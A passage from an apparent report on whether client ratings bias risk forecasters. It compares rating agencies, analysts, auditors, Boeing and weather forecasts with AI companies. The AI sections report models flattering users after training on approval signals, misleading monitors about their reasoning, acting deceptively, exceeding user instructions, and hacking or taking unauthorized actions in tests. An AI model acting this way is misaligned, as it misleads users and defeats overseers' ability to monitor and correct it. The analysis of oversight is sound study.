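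Moody's seems to have wanted accurate ratings from people who did not upset clients, and it did not clearly reward optimism. Kisgen and colleagues interpret the results as a balance between investors, who want accuracy, and borrowers, who want high grades. If the same holds for risk forecasting, a company could sincerely value accuracy and still teach its forecasters to be cautious about giving warnings.

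There are other explanations. Moody's did not assign analysts to companies at random, and the researchers could not see performance reviews. Analysts who downgrade often may also be hasty or difficult to work with, and a rating below S&P's may be wrong. A downgrade can also push a weak company closer to default, which gives an agency a respectable reason to discourage frequent downgrades.

In 2007, American regulators began annual audits of credit rating agencies, checking whether they followed their own stated methods, not whether their ratings were right. Moody's then appeared to give accuracy less weight in promotions, although the financial crisis came at the same time and may explain the change. If the audits caused it, judging forecasters by their methods may also lead them to follow the procedure and care less about being right.

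### Asking the banks to name problem analysts

Froeba, a former senior vice president at Moody's, had worked for ten years in the group that rated collateralized debt obligations. Froeba (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, after a change of leadership, two managers met the major investment banks and invited them to identify "problem" managers and analysts at Moody's, and that the banks had plenty of complaints.

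Among the practices in these professions, Moody's questioning of banks about its analysts comes closest to a client satisfaction survey. Froeba believed that nobody lost a job directly because of the answers. But the banks learned that Moody's would side with them. They could ask it to keep a particular analyst off their deals, or to give all their deals to a more flexible one. Cooperative analysts got better reviews, bigger bonuses and promotions. When Froeba joined in 1997, analysts' worst fear was getting a rating wrong, but by 2007 they most feared damaging a client relationship or losing market share.

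Management had presented the changes as better service, such as making sure that analysts returned clients' calls, which supporters of client ratings would also ask for. Froeba's account suggests that a reasonable request for responsiveness can turn into pressure on analysts' conclusions when the people who answer the survey also bring in the revenue. But this is one former insider's account, and by then Froeba was working for a firm that advised on CDOs.

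Documents from the time support parts of it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2010) published an August 2006 email in which an S&P employee complained that colleagues had become so beholden to big clients that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome which they mistakenly tag as Customer Value creation". In a January 2006 email, someone at Moody's listed protecting market share first among the year's top achievements. But some employees resisted. In 2005, one at S&P warned by email that changing the criteria to win a deal put the whole business at risk.

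The leaders of Moody's knew about the conflict. According to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, its chief executive wrote that he gave team leaders targets for both rating quality and market share and expected them to "square the circle". The Center for Public Integrity quotes the chief risk officer warning in October 2007 that bankers' constant pitches could color analysts' judgement, "sometimes improving it, other times degrading it". Similarly, an AI company's launch team may correct a forecaster's mistake in the same conversation in which it presses for a lower risk estimate.

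### Banks hire accurate analysts

Clients can also reward an expert with a job. Investment banks often hire from the rating agencies and pay much more, so critics suspected analysts of giving generous ratings in the hope of an offer. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that the banks mostly hired analysts for reasons other than generous ratings. Kempf followed 245 Moody's analysts who had rated 24,406 mortgage-backed and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later revised ratings that no longer fitted, and Kempf used the size of the revisions to measure the original analyst's inaccuracy.

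Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to join a prestigious bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points from a base of about 7%. Optimism in general did not improve their chances. Kempf also estimated that better job prospects at these banks made analysts markedly more accurate, presumably because they worked harder to show their skill. On this evidence, forbidding such moves could make ratings worse.

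The exception is that analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found the same thing by comparing analysts' ratings of companies they were about to join with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered.

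These results are consistent if a bank wants both skilled staff and a high rating for the deal it is currently selling. Most hires reflected the desire for skilled staff, because analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating at the time, according to Kempf's 2017 draft. A client's satisfaction rating after a launch is closer to the desire for a high rating, since the client has just received a forecast about its own product. A product team that has never depended on a forecaster's conclusions might judge the forecaster's skill more fairly.

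Kempf also mentions in the draft that internal promotions showed no clear relation to accuracy in the part of Moody's that rated these securities. Kisgen and colleagues did find one among analysts who rated ordinary corporate debt. Moody's may therefore have rewarded accuracy less in the new and complicated business where ratings later failed, although Kempf does not test this in detail.

### How far reputation protects the experts

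A rating agency sells opinions, so it has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this argument had good support. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies had been delaying downgrades to please important clients, the bond market should have anticipated those clients' downgrades. They found little sign of this and concluded that reputation mattered more than conflicts of interest.

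A later study by Sam Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues, described by Penn State, supports the same view. They examined 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 and found that the agencies rated riskier companies more accurately and more cautiously. Rating mistakes are conspicuous when a company soon goes bankrupt, and Bonsall thinks the agencies assign their best analysts to riskier companies to protect their reputations.

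Reputation seems to restrain credit rating agencies less when clients can easily go elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that as a third agency grew in a market that two had dominated, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative. Froeba similarly says that Moody's kept producing good ratings where rivals posed no threat.

These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because the researchers measured different things. A rating agency could take great care over companies near bankruptcy and still be slow to make a small downgrade that costs a healthy client money. In an AI company, reputation should likewise protect warnings about a spectacular cyberattack better than warnings about a gradual rise in fraud. But outsiders rarely learn which forecaster said what, so a forecaster's reputation depends mainly on colleagues, including the launch team.

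Changing who pays for credit ratings doesn't guarantee better ones. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared the three big agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. The agencies also differ in other ways, such as size and access to information, so who pays is only one of several influences on their ratings.

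### Familiarity with the client

Some of the bias may come from long acquaintance, which would also affect forecasters whom nobody rates. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2013), in *Are Credit Ratings Subjective?*, linked the ratings of 1,721 companies to the analysts responsible at all three agencies. When agencies disagreed about the same company at the same time, the analysts' personal tendencies explained about 30% of the variation, even though credit rating is a long-established business with standard methods.

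The longer an analyst had covered a company, the more optimistic and less accurate the ratings became. *A Closer Look at Credit Rating Processes* (Dinkelaker, Mattig and Morkoetter, 2019) found that when a new analyst took over the rating of a large American company between 2002 and 2015, rating changes, including downgrades, tended to become more frequent. Both results fit the theory that professionals gradually come to favor a client without noticing. They also suggest that a forecaster who sits permanently with one launch team, as supporters of close working relationships might want, may become less critical even if the team has no say in the forecaster's appraisal.

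### Stock analysts whose employer wants the deal

Analysts who forecast companies' profits for investors are in some ways closer to risk forecasters, because a colleague may have a stake in the forecast. Many work for firms that also underwrite shares, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. The firm's underwriters do not want its analysts to be gloomy about a company the firm is trying to win or keep as a client.

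Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. They compared each analyst's profit forecasts with the average of other analysts covering the same companies, and tracked whether the analyst moved to a more or less prestigious firm. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move up.

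Analysts' careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when their own firm had underwritten the shares they covered. The same happened during the stock market boom of the late 1990s, when optimistic forecasts were especially useful for selling shares. A mere preference for cheerful people would not easily explain the link with underwriting.

Kisgen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of Hong and Kubik, who studied moves between firms rather than promotions within one. Hong and Kubik could not observe why a firm hired anyone. An employer may have valued an optimistic analyst for bringing in business or getting on well with company managers, without caring about the forecasts, but an honest pessimist's career would still suffer.

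### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

All the studies so far compare people whose situations differed for reasons that nobody fully controlled. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the work.

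The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories and, for two years, put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system. It made four changes:

- The regulator assigned the auditor at random, so the factory had no choice.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
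- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so differences in character or skill between auditors cannot explain the result.

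The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. This is rare evidence that truthful reports can prevent harm. However, the regulator could punish violations, and without that threat the factories might have ignored better audits.

The trial was random, so the new system caused the improvement, but we can't tell which part of the system was responsible because no group of factories received only one of the changes. Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory might have been enough, or auditors might have kept inventing numbers if nobody had repeated the measurements. Nor can we tell how much the accuracy pay added by comparing the two years, because auditors and factories also had time to learn how the system worked.

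The repeat measurements are the hardest part for an AI company to copy. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but nobody can remeasure a 12% chance of misuse that way. A second team could repeat the tests behind the forecast, which would catch a false test result but not a generous interpretation of a true one. Another difference is that the auditors in Gujarat reported false facts, while most shading by forecasters would probably be milder and harder to detect.

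### Boeing's engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking. At Boeing, these engineers act for the regulator but receive their salaries from the company whose aircraft they approve. Aircraft program managers want approval on schedule, much as a launch team does.

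After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people. Boeing had by then reorganized a unit of engineers to protect them from interference. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

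This is the closest parallel in any outside profession to a risk forecaster whose client influences the next pay review. But the panel described what managers could do and did not measure whether it changed anyone's findings. Nobody has compared the approvals of engineers who faced such pressure with those of engineers who did not. The engineers also have a duty to the regulator, so they can appeal to someone outside the company, an option that a forecaster at an AI company may not have.

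Even so, Boeing's reorganization shows that a company can give its safety staff a separate reporting line while the people they check keep some influence over their pay. To know whether an AI company's forecasters are independent, one would have to ask who contributes to decisions about their pay and layoffs, as well as whom they report to.

### Too much rain in the forecast

Clients don't always prefer reassurance, and some commercial weather forecasts seem to overstate the chance of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the channel's forecasts with the actual weather at 42 places over 14 months. The mid-range probabilities for the next few days were well calibrated, but the low ones were too high. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only about 5% of the time.

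A plausible explanation is that the channel wanted to please viewers. People blame the forecaster when it rains after a dry forecast, but are mostly glad when a forecast of rain turns out wrong and the sun shines. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a senior scientist at the channel more or less admitted this, saying that an unbiased forecast would probably get the company into trouble. Silver adds that the government's National Weather Service, which does not compete for viewers, was well calibrated.

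Bickel and Kim could observe the forecasts but not the motive behind them. Local showers can miss the gauge used to determine whether it rained, which would make small probabilities look too high. The channel's forecasters also seemed to avoid saying 50%, perhaps because it sounds indecisive. That habit also suggests concern about the audience, but a different concern from keeping people dry.

Viewers' feelings are enough to produce such a bias. Suppose a viewer is nine times as annoyed by unexpected rain as by a needless umbrella, and the forecaster wants to cause as little annoyance as possible. If p is the chance of rain, the forecaster should predict rain when

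9 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means whenever p is above 10%. For a client who is nine times as annoyed by a needless delay as by a missed danger, the two weights change places and the threshold becomes 90%. The forecaster's wish to please is the same in both cases, and only the client's fears differ.

Experiments on credit ratings support the same conclusion. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for an investor produced ratings biased by that investor's position. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinize the rating. Well-informed readers inside an AI company could similarly reduce bias in forecasts, provided they see both the forecast and the reasons for it.

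Some internal clients at AI companies fear missed risks more than delays. A security team will take much of the blame for a break-in but loses little if a launch slips by two weeks. If such a team rated the forecasters, they would probably give it too many warnings. The forecaster in the running example, whose honest estimate is 12%, might report 20% to a security team and 6% to a launch team.

Exaggerating a risk can do less harm than playing it down when the mistakes are minor and frequent. Someone who watches the same weather forecast every day can learn that 20% means "probably dry". A launch team sees only a handful of forecasts a year, too few to learn how to correct for the exaggeration, and each false alarm may delay a launch by weeks. After a few false alarms, the team may ignore a correct warning.

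Weather forecasting also shows that quick feedback does not remove bias by itself. Everyone knows by evening whether it rained, so the channel could easily have corrected its low probabilities, but it had little reason to if viewers were content.

### How close each case comes to an AI company

Boeing's engineers are the closest match to the forecasters, because they work for the same company as the people who want their approval, and those people could influence the engineers' pay. Stock analysts at firms that underwrite the shares they cover are the next closest. Their colleagues in underwriting are in effect internal clients, although Hong and Kubik measured analysts' moves to other firms rather than appraisals by those colleagues.

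The Moody's analysts are a more distant comparison. Their clients were outside companies, and managers who wanted to keep the business passed on those clients' wishes. A launch team also brings in revenue, but it cannot switch to another risk department unless the company allows it, so the pressure on forecasters is probably weaker than it was at Moody's. But Moody's analysts published their ratings under their own names, and investors could check the ratings against bond prices and defaults. Most forecasters at AI companies lack that protection.

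Gujarat's auditors were outside contractors who measured physical quantities and often reported false values. The Weather Channel is the case least like that of AI risk forecasters, because its mass audience has no power over any particular forecaster.

The quality of the evidence runs almost in the opposite order. The only randomized trial concerns the auditors in Gujarat, and the Boeing panel did not measure any effect on findings. The studies of Moody's and of stock analysts have large samples and fairly similar results, but they compare people who were not randomly assigned. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that client pressure would influence risk forecasters in an AI company, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much, because none of it isolates the effect of a satisfaction score given by a colleague.

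## Evidence from AI companies

No AI company has published anything like the studies of Moody's or of the auditors in Gujarat. Evidence about the companies comes from their own announcements and from employees who talked to reporters or resigned. Some of it suggests that companies suppress warnings, and some shows them acting on warnings even when that took considerable sacrifice. But most of it concerns events that could happen whether or not internal clients rated the forecasters.

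### Bending, withholding and overruling

News coverage of AI companies tends not to distinguish three kinds of event. In the running example, if the forecaster shades the 12% estimate, they have *bent* the assessment. If the forecaster reports 12% and the company does not disclose the figure, the company has *withheld* the assessment. If an executive reads the 12% estimate and approves the launch anyway, the executive has *overruled* it.

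The argument against client satisfaction ratings predicts only that forecasters will bend their forecasts to please the clients who grade them. A company could still withhold or overrule forecasts even if its forecasters had guaranteed jobs and fixed salaries, and taking the rating away from the client would not stop it. Overruling a warning can also be legitimate, since somebody has to choose which risks are worth taking, and it at least means the warning reached the person who decides.

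In theory, overruling warnings or withholding reports could lead forecasters to slant later ones. Forecasters whose warnings never change anything may stop writing them, and a company that keeps its reports secret loses the outside readers who might notice a slanted one. No AI company has released data for testing either idea.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

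The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracked measures such as how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model before launch, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

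OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI models closely, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

In this case OpenAI overruled its testers' warning, and nothing in its account suggests that they had softened it. But the warning was weak. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no tester explicitly raised it, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. If the testers had only a vague impression, a vague warning was an accurate report of it. We would need to know what they privately thought to rule out softening, and the only account comes from the company that overruled them.

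Heeding the testers would have meant postponing one of several updates to an existing model, so little was at stake commercially. But their warning was vague, and no outside incident had yet made sycophancy an urgent subject at the company, so the company gave more weight to favorable user data.

The update's training is closer to a test of satisfaction ratings, with the model as the adviser. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.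 It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

An OpenAI model became more agreeable after the company gave more weight in training to how much people liked its advice, even though it was still rewarded for other qualities. This suggests that client ratings could have a similar effect on forecasters, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of this one. Training also shapes a model much more thoroughly than an annual review shapes a person, and a forecaster has professional standards and a conscience to weigh against the rating.

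After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This would give testers' unease more weight relative to user satisfaction.

### Economic research that stayed inside

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that made AI look bad, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly quit over the conflict, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

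One of them was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes him as frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

OpenAI's economists, by contrast, say in *The “How” and “Why”* that they spend most of their time on reports, papers and data analysis, and on sharing the results with the world. OpenAI's report on how AI might disrupt jobs, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects. The company is therefore willing to discuss the subject in public, though this report can't show what it chose not to publish.

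If WIRED's sources are right, this is mainly a case of withholding. The researchers themselves raised the concern, and no outside incident had forced the company to respond. Publication might have hurt OpenAI's reputation or its standing with lawmakers, but it would not have delayed a model. A team that has to act as an advocate might also avoid questions with awkward answers. That would be closer to bending, like a forecaster skipping a test to avoid finding bad news.

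Similar disputes at OpenAI go back further. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. When Brundage left, he announced that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its staff to other teams, and that the economists would work under a new chief economist.

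We can learn little from these disputes about what the company's executives hear in private. Secrecy could make internal reports blunter, because a forecaster who expects no outside readers doesn't have to worry about how a sentence would look in a newspaper. But wide readership seems to restrain bias in other professions, and internal findings have fewer independent readers.

### Employees who expect executives to overrule them

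*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

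An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

These employees fear that executives will overrule them, though no executive had yet done so in the case they describe. Their debates are evidence that some people at these companies dare to express alarm. But they spoke to a reporter anonymously, and some may have been franker with her than with the people who decide their promotions. It is also unclear how many of the two dozen shared the fear about profits.

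Executives at AI companies may be called out of touch because they sincerely underestimate the danger. This could happen if managers send back unwelcome drafts more often than welcome ones, as Pillar saw in intelligence. But executives may instead have heard every warning and disagreed, or considered risks and benefits that their staff did not. The reporting does not establish which explanation is correct.

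Mills also reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. If so, test results will become harder to interpret, and forecasters will have to rely more on judgement, which a wish to please their clients can sway.

### The warning about Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations, along with expert assessments, led the company to conclude on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, this was about the worst news its evaluators could have given the company. OpenAI told Axios the next day, according to the outlet's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

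The warning came from people doing the work of risk forecasters. In response, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, a significant number of those tasks were still paused, and OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

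The Hugging Face breach weakens what would otherwise be the best available evidence against suppression. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, and people outside the company knew. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. The two-week pause in training also began after the breach and was not a response to Astra. OpenAI has since described it as a way to strengthen its training infrastructure. Astra was not involved in the breach. The steps that clearly follow from the evaluators' finding are the pause on August 7 and a new rule that monitors must watch Astra whenever it uses tools. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have moved as fast without the breach.

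The evidence was also unusually clear. A client can dispute a forecaster's 12% estimate more easily than a perfect score on a test of writing exploits. The framework's wording helped too, because it let evaluators say they "cannot rule out" a capability without claiming that it exists. That statement is easier to make and harder to attack than a prediction of disaster. Forecasters have less protection when the results are borderline and the client can demand proof of danger.

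OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold, so the evaluators' finding was kept. The company could still launch because its framework permits the release of a Critical model with strong enough safeguards. By late August, the launch date depended on whether the safeguards were judged sufficient. OpenAI decided that they were, which was also what a launch team would have wanted to hear. The decision may still have been right, since the company had spent weeks improving the safeguards. But the assessment of the safeguards would reveal more about pressure on forecasters than the capability rating would.

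OpenAI had also acted on an internal finding before the summer's incidents. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, the company announced that it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. It did not cite a biological incident as the reason or say that the finding delayed a model.

### A launch that OpenAI canceled

OpenAI's September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss. The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the launch after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model showed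 what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for directions.

The decision disrupted a product launch that was only weeks away. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a fairly close call, and in theory testers are most likely to shade their findings in such cases. If OpenAI's testers had habitually understated risks for their clients, this model might well have passed. The decision also fits the company's promise after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a launch.

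The breach at Hugging Face may also have mattered here. No new incident appears in these accounts, but the company had just spent weeks tightening its controls because models had taken unauthorized actions. People there would have paid attention that September to a finding that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions. A forecaster with an equally borderline finding about a danger that had not recently embarrassed anyone might have had more trouble getting their attention.

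OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier that day. Jain spoke to the newspaper, so the company was not hiding the decision by then, but it is unclear whether or when OpenAI would have announced it unprompted.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic, too, slowed down after incidents that outsiders knew about. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The incidents themselves alerted the company, so the pause shows little about whether it would have listened to a forecaster who had predicted them.

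In mid-August, shortly before it disclosed this pause, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic had already paused its own training at that point. If it had, the statement withheld something important, but that would not show what the company's risk experts had written.

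On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei denies that an incident, or a credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

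Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models and might extend the delay. Its shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock proves little, but it is some evidence that caution need not be ruinous.

If Amodei's account is right, no outside incident forced this delay, but Anthropic was under pressure from critics. On the day of its stock market debut that month, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months.

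The larger problem is that nobody has identified a forecaster whose warning led to the delay. Amodei had publicly argued for a slower pace, so as a client he may have wanted a pessimistic forecast. If so, the episode contradicts the assumption that executives always want reassurance, but it doesn't show that Anthropic rewards people who tell executives what they don't want to hear.

Amodei described a much older delay at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thinks this had real commercial consequences. There was no public disaster to learn from at that point. However, this is a chief executive's recollection of a decision that reflects well on his company, and again there is no forecaster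 in the account.

### What never reaches the public record

A canceled launch is hard to hide, and a company has reasons to publicize a delay. Nolan observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Overruled warnings become public if something goes wrong or an employee talks. A softened warning usually leaves no evidence, because the model launches on time and the file contains a reassuring report that everybody accepted.

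Announced delays are therefore weak evidence about shading. Suppose a company's forecasters privately arrive at eight serious concerns in a year. The company acts on half of the warnings it receives and announces every resulting delay. If the forecasters report all eight concerns, the chance of at least one announced delay is

1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%.

If they shade half of their concerns until nobody notices them, each concern has only a one-in-four chance of leading to a delay, and the chance of at least one is

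1 − 0.75⁸ = 90%.

If an outsider initially thinks honest and shading companies are equally common, learning that a company announced a delay should lower their estimate of the chance that its forecasters shade from 50% to about 47%. Counting the delays would help more, since the honest company would average four a year and the shading company two. But an honest company with only four concerns would also average two delays, and outsiders don't know how many concerns there were.

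The delays of 2026 show that AI companies do not suppress every unwelcome warning. GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because the decision to delay it was both close and costly.

The public record also leaves out many successes. When a forecaster persuades a launch team to add a safeguard or run another test, and the launch goes smoothly, newspapers don't report it. These small corrections may be the most common result of honest forecasting, so a count of scandals would make the companies look worse than they are. The pauses of August and September may not be typical either, because they followed the worst incidents the industry had yet disclosed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

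After an incident, investigators have a rare chance to check whether staff softened their warnings, by comparing what staff wrote beforehand with what they later say they believed. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on outside reviews of the summer's incidents. If such reviews covered private expectations and early drafts as well as the models' behavior, they could show whether anyone had seen the danger and understated it. People's memories would be unreliable, since many would like to have foreseen the incident.

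### Staff who can leave

AI researchers have more power over their employers than most people whose work a client rates. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep top researchers. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized.

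A forecaster who could easily find another job has less to fear from a launch team's bad review. Outside job prospects might even improve the forecasts, as they seem to have improved ratings at Moody's. But Moody's published its analysts' ratings, whereas AI companies keep much of their forecasters' writing private. The researchers with the most leverage are those who make models more capable, and Curi does not say whether risk forecasters are equally hard to replace.

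In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the training pauses that followed, although the incidents themselves would explain the pauses just as well. The letter is not a good measure of how much dissent the companies tolerate, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. An employee who tells their own launch team that its model is too dangerous to ship has less support.

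A better example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed the criticism while still working there. OpenAI, by contrast, fired three employees around the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. A company is entitled to protect secrets that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the dismissals might also discourage forecasters from taking warnings outside the company.

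Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 were left. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". Jan Leike, who had also resigned, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These departures resemble the theorized pattern in which a team gradually loses its most worried forecasters, except that these staff seem to have left by choice. The figure is one former employee's estimate, covers safety researchers in general, and doesn't count replacements.

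Some of those who leave continue the work elsewhere. Cunningham went to METR, and Adler co-founded a nonprofit concerned with AI standards. They can criticize a company that no longer controls their pay, but they lose access to its unreleased models and to the meetings about what to do with them.

Staff can protest most effectively against things they can see, such as an executive approving a launch despite a warning or blocking a paper's publication. They are much less likely to notice that a forecaster has reported a risk of 6% instead of 12%. The research on auditors suggests that forecasters can come to believe the lower figure themselves, in which case they won't see a reason to resign either.

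## Rating forecasters by accuracy instead

A company that distrusts its launch teams' opinions of a forecaster could rate the forecaster by accuracy instead. The forecaster gives a probability for each outcome, and a reviewer later compares the forecast with what happened, regardless of whether the launch team liked the report. Statisticians have long had scoring methods under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Getting outcomes to score is harder, because the worst harms are rare or slow to appear, and a good warning may prevent them.

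### The Brier and logarithmic scores

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, traces scoring rules to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the reported probability of harm and the outcome, which is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the harm occurs and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

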